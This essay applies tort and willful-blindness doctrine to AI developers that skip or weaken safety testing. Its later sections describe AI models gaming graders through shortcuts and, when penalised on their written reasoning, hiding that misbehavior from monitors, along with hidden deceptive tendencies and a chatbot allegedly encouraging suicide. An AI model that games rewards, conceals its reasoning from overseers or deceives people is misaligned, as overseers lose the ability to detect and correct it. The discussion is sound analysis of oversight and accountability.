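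The bad test catches only 5 percent of dangerous models, and its alarms are misleading because it goes off more often for safe models than for dangerous ones. If a victim complained that the company had not run it, the company could fairly answer that no sensible developer would have paid for it. But the lack of a useful test would not excuse releasing the model without the safeguard, because the chance of danger is still 5 percent and the safeguard still averts $40 million of harm for $30 million.

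With these figures, testing is better than doing nothing if the test catches more than about 13 percent of dangerous models, but it is better than installing the safeguard on every model only if it catches more than about 39 percent. If experts testify that the test's true detection rate is between the two, the victim should base the claim mainly on the missing safeguard.

The duty to test matters more when the danger is less likely. If the chance is 3 percent instead of 5, the safeguard averts only $24 million of harm, so installing it without a test is no longer worth the $30 million cost. The 60 percent test, however, still yields a net benefit of almost $9 million. A developer could reasonably choose not to install the safeguard as a blanket precaution, but it would still be unreasonable not to test whether the model needed it.

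Hand's formula can lead a company to choose the option that leaves more expected harm, which is an uncomfortable result. At the original 5 percent, using the good test leaves an expected $26 million of harm, because it misses 20 of the 50 dangerous models and the safeguard is imperfect. Installing the safeguard on every model leaves only $10 million. The test is still the better choice under the formula, because a dollar the company saves counts the same as a dollar of injury to a stranger. People who think strangers' safety should weigh more will reject that. A company that installed the safeguard on every model would hardly look careless to the people it had protected, even if it had spent more than the formula required.

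Judges do not always reason this way about small risks either. In *Borel*, the Fifth Circuit relied on an earlier case about a polio vaccine that gave the disease to roughly one person in a million. The manufacturer thought the risk too small to mention, but the judges held that people were entitled to weigh it for themselves. A warning is usually a small burden, so Hand's formula would often support giving one too. But a warning mainly helps people who can refuse the product, and hospital patients have no say in whether a stranger uses an AI model to attack the hospital's computers.

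## The view that liability law in practice rewards not finding out

Suppose a company sells a cleaning spray without testing what it does to the lungs. Twenty years later, a cleaner who used it every day develops a lung disease. She can argue that a reasonable company would have tested the spray. But she also has to prove that the spray made her ill, and her best evidence would be the study the company never ran.

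Courts can therefore condemn a company for not finding out and still leave it better off than one that found out. If a competitor had run the study and found a danger, its customers could have used the results against it. Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American courts in effect give manufacturers immunity for ignorance and penalize them for knowledge.

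### Who has to produce the evidence

Wagner wrote about illnesses such as cancer, which appear long after the exposure and can have many causes, so their cause is usually harder to prove than that of a hand crushed in a machine. Courts expect the victim to produce scientific research showing that the product can cause her kind of illness, and she must also show that it more likely than not caused hers. Some courts insist on epidemiological studies, which examine disease in groups of people, but no such studies exist for most substances.

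Some of this evidence cannot practically or ethically be collected. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others, and the obvious experiments on people would be unethical. Wagner calls such uncertainty "trans-scientific", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. Other evidence is missing only because nobody has paid for an ordinary study, and she calls this uncertainty preventable. She objects that courts make the victim bear the consequences of both kinds.

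The distinction applies fairly well to AI. A two-week evaluation could determine whether a model can guide a novice through a simulated attack on a hospital's network, but there may be no test that could determine how often strangers will use the model for real attacks.

The manufacturer can usually resolve preventable uncertainty at the lowest cost. It knows what is in the product, even when that is a trade secret, and it hears customers' complaints. It can also change the design before the first sale. Government laboratories of the time took six to eight years to study a single substance, and few victims could afford a study.

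Courts do impose a duty to test, as *Borel* did on asbestos manufacturers. But a victim who proves that a company broke this duty still loses if she cannot prove causation, even when the lack of testing is the reason she cannot. A company that does test is not reliably rewarded either. Some states protect manufacturers whose research was as good as the science of the day allowed, but victims can often choose to sue in a state that doesn't. If the research falls slightly short, the company loses this protection, and the victim can still use any bad results against it.

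Wagner's most striking figure dates from 1984, when the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated that there was no toxicity information for about 80 percent of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce. For drugs and their ingredients, which face much stricter testing rules, the share was 25 percent. This difference suggests that companies test more when regulators make them, but not that liability rules discouraged testing of the other chemicals. Companies might have tested too little even without those rules, because customers rarely choose a product for its long-term safety research, and the managers who skip a study may have left long before anyone falls ill. Wagner concedes that she cannot prove the law was responsible.

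She also found that, across 43 chemicals, the number of reported court cases about a chemical correlated strongly with the number of epidemiological studies of it (0.94, where 1 is perfect). She reads this as evidence that research leads to lawsuits, but the effect also runs the other way. After families sued over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, scientists studied it more because it had become a hot topic. Long-term laboratory studies showed no such correlation with court cases, which would be surprising if every kind of adverse research attracted lawsuits.

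The case histories are more persuasive. A.H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured tens of thousands of women. One of its scientific directors wrote in a memo that the company had inadequate animal data on the device's long-term safety. A California court later found substantial evidence that Robins had consciously decided not to test the device.

### What a test can cost the company that runs it

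Some invented figures show how large the incentive can be. Suppose the company has stopped selling its cleaning spray and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the spray was harmful. If it was, it has already done $100 million of harm. Assume that victims who can prove causation will win. Without a test, they could prove it in 20 percent of cases, using other people's research. If the company runs a $1 million test and the spray turns out to be harmful, they could prove it in 90 percent. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

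| Company's choice | Victims who can prove causation | Expected compensation | Cost of test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Test | 90% | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No test, but the court presumes causation | 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under the ordinary rule, testing makes the company $8 million worse off. Even a free test would make it $7 million worse off, because the test cannot undo the harm and only helps victims prove what caused it. The gap disappears if courts presume causation against a company that did not test (last row).

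The incentive not to test is much weaker before the first sale, when there are no past victims. The company could then spend $1 million on the test and drop the spray if it proved harmful, instead of facing an expected $2 million in compensation. Testing would save $1 million on average, but it would also carry a 10 percent chance of losing the profits from the spray. The company would therefore do better to test unless it expected those profits to exceed $10 million.

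AI developers often have released and unreleased products at the same time. A new model may share much of its training with models already in use, so a bad result before its release could also be evidence about those earlier models.

### When liability gives a company a reason to look

The economist Steven Shavell modeled the decision to acquire information in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). He found that the decision depends heavily on whether a court judges a company by what it knew or by what it should have known.

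Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a factory's waste is toxic. If it is, it will do $10 million of harm. A $2 million filter would prevent all of that harm, and a $100,000 test would show whether the waste is toxic. Without the test, the filter is not worth buying, because it would prevent only $1 million of expected harm.

If the court considers only what the factory's owner actually knew, an owner who doesn't test pays nothing, because it was reasonable not to buy the filter. Testing would cost the owner $300,000 on average, counting the $100,000 test and the one-in-ten chance of needing the filter. The owner would turn down even a free test, since it might show that the filter is needed. If the court asks what the owner should have known, skipping such a cheap and useful test is negligent, and the owner faces an expected $1 million in compensation. Under this rule or strict liability,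 the owner is better off testing.

This is a good argument for the duty of inquiry, but Wagner objects that Shavell assumes victims can get the evidence they need from someone else. Her objection is decisive in the factory example. If only 20 percent of victims could prove causation without the test, the untested factory's expected liability would fall from $1 million to $200,000. Testing would still cost $300,000, so the owner would not test even under strict liability.

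*How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar 2005) reached a similar conclusion about products people have already bought. In its model, a manufacturer hears that its product may be dangerous and decides whether to pay for research and whether to recall it. Strict liability leads to the right choices if customers and courts have the same information as the manufacturer. If they do not, a recall alerts past customers who might never have sued, so the manufacturer recalls too rarely. It also does too little research, because it has less use for bad news it would be reluctant to act on.

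He gives the example of Baycol, a cholesterol drug that Bayer recalled in August 2001. Nobody had sued over it before the recall, but within a year there were close to 15,000 lawsuits. In this account, the lawsuits result from the recall, not the research. A company that could test in secret and then do nothing would avoid them, but its tests would leave a record that lawyers might one day find.

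### Punitive damages for what a company knew

Such a record can also expose a company to punitive damages, because if it keeps selling a product after its own research has revealed a danger, the victims' lawyers will almost certainly call this reckless and ask for them. Wagner describes *Hopkins v. Dow Corning* (1994), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages for a woman with silicone breast implants. Dow Corning had put similar implants into four dogs. The implants seemed to work properly after six months, but after two years there was inflammation that pointed to an immune reaction. The company held back the study for several years and then published it without the bad findings.

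Dow Corning could have avoided this part of the case against it by publishing the study honestly and acting on it. In that sense, punitive damages penalize what a company does with its knowledge, not the research itself. But executives deciding whether to commission a study may expect the company to keep selling a profitable product even if the results are bad, in which case they are safer without the study.

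Juries also punish companies for not looking. In *Hopkins*, the evidence included Dow Corning's failure to test its implants adequately. In *Havner v. Merrell Dow*, a Texas jury awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages to a family who blamed Bendectin for a birth defect, though the judge halved the punitive award. Several jurors said in a survey that they had spent more time on the manufacturer's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence, even though the evidence of causation was weak.

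Wagner suspects that jurors relax the causation rule when a company's failure to test has left the victim without proof. Experiments with mock juries offer some support. Jurors were less likely to side with the victim when they heard the evidence on causation separately from the evidence of negligence. If she is right, ignorance is riskier for companies than the formal rule implies. But they may still win on appeal. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the *Havner* verdict in 1997 because the evidence of causation was not good enough.

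### Making ignorance more expensive

Wagner proposes that courts or legislatures do openly what she thinks juries already do in secret. If a company had not done minimal testing, perhaps one or two short laboratory studies, the victim would have to show only that she had normal or foreseeable contact with the product and that it might plausibly have caused a serious illness like hers. The court would then presume causation, and the company could rebut the presumption, if necessary by running the tests late.

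The ordinary rules would still apply to a company that had done the minimal tests. A company that had tested comprehensively, published the results and found little risk would be immune from suit, even if later research showed the product was harmful. She would give companies five to ten years' notice before the new rules applied.

In practice, a company that did not test might have to pay more than the $10 million in the spray example, because people who fell ill for other reasons could also rely on the presumption, and the company might not be able to prove them wrong. Wagner accepts that her rule could be punitive in this way, but thinks this is justified because the minimal tests are cheap and companies that skip them so often escape notice.

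More awkwardly, a company whose minimal tests came out badly could stop there, and the victim would again have to prove causation. Wagner admits this weakness but prefers a short, clear list of tests to a better one that lawyers would keep arguing about. Such a list would be harder to write for AI models, because a test adequate for last year's models may miss what this year's can do.

Margaret Berger, an authority on the law of evidence, went further in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). She proposed that victims no longer have to prove that a substance can cause their kind of illness, and that companies instead be liable for failing to develop and share the information people need to assess the risk. Wagner changes who has to prove causation, whereas Berger treats the failure to investigate as the wrong itself, similar to what Husak and Callender proposed for people who avoid checking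 a suitcase. Her approach describes the company's fault more accurately, but it might make careless companies pay people their products never harmed.

Ben-Shahar would instead reduce liability for companies that recall their products. He assumes that after a recall, people whose illness had another cause will also sue and win, so he thinks companies that recall already pay too much. He considers multiplying the damages against companies that do not recall, by five in the spray example, but doubts that courts could work out the right number. Reducing liability avoids that difficulty at the victims' expense. To close most of the gap in the example, the liability of the company that tested would have to fall from $9 million to $2 million, and most of the people who could now prove what had happened to them would get nothing.

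### Why the problem is worse for AI

Ramakrishnan thinks that any liability to pay compensation gives AI developers some reason not to investigate or disclose the harm they may have caused. He thinks this is true of tort law in general, but finds it "distinctively troubling" for AI because the developers have so much of the expertise and technology. The public depends on them to discover dangers that nobody yet understands well, such as AI systems that evade human control.

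Wagner found that 95 percent of 195 studies of her 43 chemicals' effects on people had authors at universities or research institutions. Outside researchers can study a chemical once they have a sample and some people who have been exposed to it. Independent testers of the most advanced AI models, by contrast, often rely on developers' voluntary cooperation for access, which Ramakrishnan points out gives them a reason not to upset the developers. If a developer does not look for a danger, there may be nobody else in a good position to find it before someone gets hurt.

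Proving causation may be easier for some AI harms than for cancer, though. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, the conversation may still be on the user's phone. But if someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims may struggle to show that the attacker used it, or that the attack would have failed without it. Developers have the most to gain from ignorance in cases like the hospital attack.

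Strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Ramakrishnan writes that, compared with negligence, it strengthens the incentive to avoid information in one respect and weakens it in another. It may weaken the incentive because victims do not have to prove fault, so an internal test showing that the developer knew about a danger and did too little matters less than it would in a negligence case. But a developer also cannot defend itself by showing how carefully it tested, and has to pay once the evidence shows that its model caused the harm, which may strengthen the incentive.

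Strict liability also works poorly for harms that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release or to pay for research into which is safer. Under negligence, it might survive by showing that it took reasonable care. He concludes that no liability rule is enough by itself and that developers also need outside oversight.

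### Reasons to test anyway

In a negligence case, a company can show a jury a good testing program as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan notes that a company's lawyers can use this argument to persuade its leaders to follow the best testing practices.

Cutting tests short has the opposite effect. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, accuses OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model before Google's. If the family could prove this, a jury might judge OpenAI harshly.

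Evidence of care is most valuable to a company when victims can easily prove causation, as a saved conversation may allow. When they cannot, the company may not need that evidence. In the spray example, the test would pay for itself only if the company defeated about eight in nine of the claims that the test made provable. The company probably would not, because a test that it runs after the last sale is weak evidence that it was careful before the first.

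Testing can also prevent future harm, which the spray example left out. Suppose the company is still selling the spray and, if the spray is harmful, continued sales will do another $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would avert an expected $10 million of injuries. But without the test, most future victims could not prove causation either, so the company's expected liability would be only $4 million, compared with a total expected cost of $10 million with the test. The future harm would have to exceed $400 million before testing became cheaper for the company, even without counting the profits it would lose by withdrawing the spray.

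Testing can be cheaper for a company that expects the truth to come out anyway. With $100 million of future harm at stake, it is cheaper once victims have a better than even chance of proving causation without the company's tests. A.H. Robins seems to have misjudged this risk. According to lawyers for the injured women, recalling the Dalkon Shield in 1974 would have cost about $50 million. Robins instead spent nearly $500 million on settlements and legal bills, and went bankrupt.

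*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation can lower the liability of responsible AI developers. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good risk management records can substantially reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. This is encouraging for developers that fix the problems they find, but less relevant to one that suspects it will find a problem it does not want to fix, since a record of the decision not to fix it would help the victims.

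Insurers could give AI developers more reason to test their agents. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers use the results of performance evaluations to set premiums for AI agents. Most of the risk from agents now falls under general policies that were not priced with AI in mind, so testing does little to lower a developer's premiums. Even with better pricing, a developer that expected bad results might choose not to test. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers run or require the evaluations, which would leave a developer that needs insurance with much less to gain from avoiding testing.

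## Whether leaving an AI evaluation undone is deliberate avoidance

A developer that saves money by not testing is not necessarily willfully blind. *Global-Tech* requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take "deliberate actions" to avoid learning it, and leaving a test undone looks more like an omission than an action. A founder who cancels a hacking evaluation has acted, but it is hard to point to anything done by a founder who never schedules one, though she may have the same suspicion and motive and ends up just as ignorant.

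The distinction is also easy to manipulate. Tests need staff, money and a place in the release schedule, so a founder who wants to avoid one can often leave the request for it unanswered. The lawyers will then dispute whether she refused the test or merely did nothing. The answer matters if a statute requires knowledge or a jury is considering punitive damages, but usually not if the victim only wants compensation for negligence.

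### The landlord who did not drive past

The classic argument for requiring an effort to avoid the truth comes from Posner (1990), in *United States v. Giovanetti*, decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Nicholas Janis, a gambler, rented out a house he owned in a Chicago suburb to members of an illegal gambling business, who took bets there by telephone. Janis knew several of them, and he knew that the man who often paid the rent was an aide to their boss. Prosecutors had to prove that Janis knew what the house was for when he rented it out.

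The house stood a short way down a side street from the road Janis took to work, and the government argued that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. Posner thought this did not justify giving the jury an ostrich instruction. The instruction would have been justified if the house had been on Janis's usual road and he had changed his route to avoid seeing it, but he had only "failed to display curiosity". The court ordered a new trial, although it saw plenty of evidence that Janis actually knew what was going on.

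Posner worried that jurors who hear the instruction without any evidence of evasion might convict people for being careless. By his standard, a founder who never asks for a hacking test resembles Janis, while one who tells her engineers to stop sending her the results of hacking exercises resembles the man who changes his route.

But Posner also accepted that the effort could be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was a man who resolutely refused to find out whether some scotch was stolen. This weakens the requirement considerably, because an effort of will looks much like a lack of interest from the outside. In *United States v. Macias* (2015), the Seventh Circuit complained that the phrase sounded like judges playing psychologist. It reversed the conviction of a bus operator who had moved drug money to Mexico and said he thought it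 came from smuggling migrants. But the court also accepted that a failure to ask questions can be so unnatural that it amounts to evasion.

### When not asking is enough

In other cases the same court has accepted evidence that consisted largely of the defendant not looking. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Pabey* (2011) summarizes the case of a man who had city workers renovate a house during the city's business hours. He had paid city workers directly for earlier jobs in their free time, but this time he avoided looking at the receipts they left in an envelope at the house, and he did not confront the workers. In the association's *U.S. v. Tantchev* (2019), an experienced shipper exported stolen cars in containers his customers had packed, and said he had never looked inside. The court upheld the ostrich instruction in both cases.

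The court's most useful decision for AI developers is probably a recent one about medical billing, reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026). Musselman, a chiropractor, owned a clinic that stuck pain-relief devices on patients' ears and billed Medicare for them under a code for surgically implanted devices. Each device cost the clinic $500 or less, and Medicare paid about $6,500. Six employees separately questioned the code. One sent her an article warning that billing advice from the devices' sellers was mostly false. Musselman then asked the manufacturer whether the clinic was committing fraud. The manufacturer referred her to its own consultant, who said the code was correct. When another employee gave Musselman research on the subject, Musselman threw it away.

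Musselman argued that she could not have been willfully blind because she had asked questions. The judges replied that "taking steps that are obviously not going to produce real answers" protects nobody. She could have called Medicare, or a billing expert with no stake in the answer. In their view, consulting an obviously unreliable source when better ones are available "surpasses recklessness".

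They also thought a jury could hold her to a heightened duty to investigate because she owned the business and oversaw its billing. They took this idea from Manion (2022), in *United States v. William Mikaitis*, in which a doctor at a weight-loss clinic had his own license at stake and asked nothing despite repeated warning signs.

*Musselman* shows only that jurors may find willful blindness on such evidence, however, because the trial judge called the instruction "a close call" and the appeals court deferred to him. The instruction also told jurors not to find willful blindness merely because she had "failed to make an effort to discover the truth", yet the appeals court relied on questions she did not ask. The two are consistent only if declining to ask despite repeated warnings is more than failing to make an effort.

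Even this more demanding view has limits. Law.co's text of the opinion discusses a man who bought a gun without asking a lawyer whether he was allowed to. The court had considered asking a lawyer too much to expect of him. The text also discusses a man who had genuinely tried several times to confirm the age of someone he was talking to online. He had no better way left to check, so he was not avoiding the truth.

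The outcomes for Janis and Musselman are easier to reconcile than the courts' descriptions of avoidance. Janis had hints about his tenants' friends, while Musselman had direct warnings about a practice she ran herself and easy ways to check them. Leaving an evaluation undone should therefore count as avoidance most readily when someone has warned the founder about a particular danger and she could order an ordinary test for it. The founder is closer to Musselman than to Janis, since she controls the model and employs people who can examine it. Her lawyer could reply that she holds no professional license and has signed no claims to Medicare, so a court may hesitate to hold her to the same heightened duty.

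Under some statutes, it matters less whether a developer avoided a test or merely omitted it. As the Supreme Court described the False Claims Act in *SuperValu*, an intentional failure to check can satisfy the Act's knowledge requirement. A developer that falsely certified a model's safety to a federal agency could therefore gain little by arguing that it had only left a test undone.

### From hiding facts to never thinking of a test

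The table ranks several kinds of conduct by how well they fit willful blindness, from best to worst. In each case, the developer releases the model, which then helps someone attack a hospital. The conduct matters partly as evidence of what the founder believed, because people seldom hide a fact from an evaluator unless they expect it to affect the result.

| What the developer does | Likeliest finding | What could change it |
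|---|---|---|
| Withholds an important fact from an outside evaluator | Willful blindness | The founder did not realize that the fact mattered |
| Deliberately trains the model to stop showing signs of misbehavior | Willful blindness, or actual knowledge | The founder sincerely thought the training would fix the misbehavior |
| Cancels a planned test after a warning | Willful blindness or recklessness | How likely the founder thought a bad result was |
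| Chooses a test known to be weak | Recklessness | A better test was ready, and the founder expected the model to fail it |
| Cuts testing time | Negligence or recklessness | Which tests the company dropped, and what staff had said about them |
| Never devises a test | Negligence, or no fault | The developer tests every model except the worrying one |
| Accidentally trains away the signs | Negligence, or no fault | The accident keeps happening |

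Withholding facts from an evaluator is close to what Pentalpha did to its patent lawyer. Some developers use outside evaluators. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

Suppose the founder hires such an evaluator to test for hacking. Her engineer has told her that the model hacks far better when it can work for several hours, but she tells nobody and gives the evaluator a version that stops after ten minutes. She knows that a clean result would mean very little. If she had forgotten the engineer's remark, or thought that ten minutes was plenty, she would be careless at most. If the engineer had shown her the model completing a full attack, she would have actual knowledge, and a court would not need the doctrine.

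Cancelling a planned test is also plainly an action, and a cancellation the day after a warning is suspicious. The harder thing to prove is that the founder thought a bad result highly probable, and was not merely reckless about a smaller chance. (In a larger company, the person who cancels the test may not be the one who heard the warning.)

The reason for cancelling may matter as well. A founder might think a bad result highly probable but cancel the test only because she cannot spare two weeks. Judge Kleinfeld would not have called her willfully blind, since she was not trying to preserve a defense. The *Heredia* majority would have asked only whether she deliberately avoided the truth. The *Global-Tech* wording, "to avoid learning of that fact", seems to favor her, because she would have been happy to learn the result if the test had taken an afternoon. If she cancelled because she had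 already decided to install the best available safeguard, she may not even have been careless.

Musselman's consultant has a fairly close equivalent in AI testing. A founder could replace a simulated attack on a hospital network with a multiple-choice quiz on computer security. If her staff had told her that the quiz could not detect the danger, and the simulation was ready to run, the quiz would help her no more than the consultant helped Musselman. But developers often use weak tests because they have nothing better, or because experts disagree about which tests are good. Those developers resemble the man who could not confirm an age online. A developer that publishes the limits of its tests also has a decent answer to the charge that it was avoiding the truth.

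### The suits over GPT-4o

Shortening a test is more ambiguous, because the company still looks for danger but spends less time looking. For example, the Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, accusing it of rushing its safety evaluation of GPT-4o. Ramakrishnan counts their suit among the first major batch of tort suits about such models. Plaintiffs in later suits have repeated the accusation. OpenAI responds that its testing was thorough.

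The accusation, if true, would support a finding of negligence. It could support recklessness if managers realized that a week was too short to examine a serious danger. Willful blindness would be much harder to prove, because the family would need evidence that someone at OpenAI thought it highly probable that the model would encourage suicidal users, and cut the testing to avoid confirming this. The motive they allege, launching before Google, suggests haste rather than a wish to stay ignorant.

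It would help to know which tests OpenAI dropped, if any. A missing test of long conversations with distressed users, particularly one staff had asked for, would matter far more to this family than a missing test for hacking. But a week might have been enough if the company had assigned more people and run everything it had planned.

Other plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of actual knowledge rather than deliberate ignorance. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that sues technology companies, announced three more suits over ChatGPT, one about a 15-year-old's suicide and two about users who allegedly developed psychosis. Its director accuses the company of "knowingly subjecting real people to the risk" of harm. But the claims include negligence and product liability, so the plaintiffs may not have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risk.

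Accusations of both kinds put OpenAI in a slightly awkward position. The more thorough its testing was, the more easily OpenAI can answer the charge of not looking, but the more reason the plaintiffs have to ask what the tests revealed. If thorough testing still missed the danger, OpenAI would have a good answer to both.

Courts have dealt with other issues first. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026, including one by Florida. Courts had by then refused to protect chatbot companies under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Those rulings remove a defense but do not decide whether any company tested enough. Tech Justice Law expects its new suits to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco about ChatGPT, where the design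 and release of GPT-4o are at issue.

### Tests that nobody devised

It is usually hard to accuse a developer of willful blindness for never devising a test, because people cannot deliberately avoid a test that has never occurred to them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives an innocent example. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide what it is doing. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

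A developer can deliberately avoid inventing a test. Suppose it builds a hacking test for each new model but tells its staff not to build one for the model that worries them most. A jury could compare the developer to Tantchev, who examined things closely in another part of his business but did not look closely inside the containers. The departure from normal practice makes the omission look like a decision. Without such a departure or some specific warning, the victim would do better to argue negligence by showing that careful developers would have devised a test.

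### Training away the signs

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it for signs of misbehavior. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this can work far better than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. But a developer can spoil the method by penalizing a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning, because the model may keep misbehaving and stop mentioning it.

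*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google, which accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good score without properly doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

According to figures that Cheng quotes from Google's safety report, terms related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts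 stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A developer that penalized that reasoning could see it become much cleaner and wrongly conclude that its model had improved.

Google was not willfully blind in this case. The penalty was an accident in a small training run that was not part of any model it released, and the company analyzed the run and published what it found. At worst someone was careless, but a negligence suit requires an injury, and there was none.

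A developer that read Google's account and then used the same penalty on purpose would be in a very different position. If it only wanted tidier reasoning for its customers to read, it might be reckless about losing a warning sign. If it expected serious misbehavior and wanted the evidence to disappear, it would fit the doctrine better than almost anyone who leaves a test undone. The equivalent for Janis would have been putting blackout curtains in his rented house. The developer might even have actual knowledge, since a developer usually has to see some misbehavior before it decides to train the signs away.

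Accidents are harder to excuse when they recur. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes the company for making this mistake several times. CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, warns that training against it may lead developers to miss misbehavior or mistake intentional misbehavior for an honest error. It adds that Anthropic does not rely heavily on monitoring this reasoning when arguing that its models are safe, and that the incidents are not representative of the company's safety work.

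Repeatedly skipping an evaluation by accident is not willful blindness, because nobody was trying to avoid learning the results. But the repetition makes ignorance of the risk less believable. If managers know that their process keeps letting the mistake through and leave it unfixed because they think the risk is worth taking, they could be reckless. If they tried to fix it and failed, they look negligent at most.

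### Declining to look inside a model

Interpretability researchers might find a danger that tests of a model's behavior miss, such as a tendency to deceive people in situations the testers never thought of. A founder who would rather not know could refuse to give the researchers time to look. Willful blindness is much harder to prove against this founder than against one who cancels a hacking test.

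Willful blindness requires a belief about a particular fact. A hacking test addresses a fairly definite question, and an engineer's report about earlier hacking exercises bears directly on it. But researchers who look inside a model often do not know what they will find. A founder may well think something strange is probably in there, but that belief is about as specific as a shipowner's worry that safety standards have slipped, which Lord Scott would not have considered enough in the *Star Sea* case.

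Even an alarming early result may not make the danger highly probable. Suppose that 5 percent of models like the founder's have a hidden tendency to deceive, and that a preliminary check is as accurate as the $2 million test that caught 60 percent of dangerous models. The check would again flag 95 harmless models for every 30 dangerous ones, so a flagged model would have a 24 percent chance of being deceptive (30 out of 125). A founder who understands these numbers and stops the research does not believe deception is highly probable. She may still be reckless if she releases the model, because 24 percent is a large risk when the possible harm is serious.

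A second alarm, from an independent method with the same error rates, would raise the chance to about 65 percent. Stopping the research at that point would look much more like willful blindness, although the Supreme Court has never said whether 65 percent is high enough.

Because the rule depends on the founder's actual belief, a statistical mistake can, oddly, also make her meet its requirement. If she forgets how rare the tendency is and treats the first alarm as near proof, she believes the probability is high, as the rule requires, whereas a founder who reasons correctly from the same alarm does not.

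A negligence claim would also be hard for the victim to win. Much interpretability work is still the kind of research that, according to Choi, developers do not have to adopt. The victim would have a stronger case if the developer normally ran a particular interpretability check on every model but skipped it once. A founder who shut down her interpretability team the week after it reported two independent signs of deception would have trouble showing that she did so only to save money.

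## Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Willful blindness requires someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A founder who makes every decision herself holds all the company's suspicions, so she can meet both conditions. In a larger company, an engineer may suspect a danger, a manager who hasn't heard about it may cancel the test to save money, and an executive who has met neither of them may approve the release. Perhaps none of them meets both conditions.

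### From employee to employer

A company has no mind of its own, so courts treat it as knowing what certain people know, which lawyers call imputation. Under the usual American rule, a company counts as knowing a fact if an employee or other agent knows it and it matters to that person's duties. If a car maker's brake tester learns that the brakes fail in cold weather, the company counts as knowing it too, even if she never tells anyone. The company would not count as knowing if only its gardener had overheard this at a party, because brakes have nothing to do with a gardener's duties. The main exception covers employees who act against the company, such as a cashier hiding his own thefts.

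American federal courts are almost as generous to prosecutors. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its traffic managers had arranged. English criminal law traditionally counts only the people who are the company's "directing mind and will". In 1971 the House of Lords cleared the supermarket chain Tesco over a misleading price in one store, because the store manager who had failed to check it was too junior to count as the company. (In 2023 Parliament widened the rule to cover senior managers, but only for economic crimes.)

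Imputation works upward, from the employee to the company. It does not make an executive personally aware of what a junior colleague knows.

### Adding up what different people know

Imputing knowledge to a company is harder when no single employee knows enough. Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* recounts that James McDonough visited the bank 31 times and withdrew more than $10,000 in cash each time by cashing two to four smaller checks at once. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but it didn't report his. Some employees knew what McDonough was doing but not that the law required a report, while others knew the law but not about McDonough.

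The trial judge in *United States v. Bank of New England* told the jurors that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew, and they convicted it. The First Circuit approved the instruction in 1987, reasoning that companies divide up their work and should not escape responsibility because they have divided up the knowledge too. This rule is called the "collective knowledge" doctrine.

The judge let the jurors find that the bank had acted willfully only if an employee had willfully failed to file or the bank had shown what LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* calls "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal duties. They could not add up employees' intentions as they could add up employees' knowledge.

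Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused to extend the doctrine to the False Claims Act in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company, known as SAIC, had advised the federal nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive materials, and the government accused it of hiding conflicts of interest. The court overturned the verdict, which the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) put at $6.49 million, and ordered a new trial because of the jury instruction on collective knowledge. The judges objected to proving guilty knowledge by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", a phrase that Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes.

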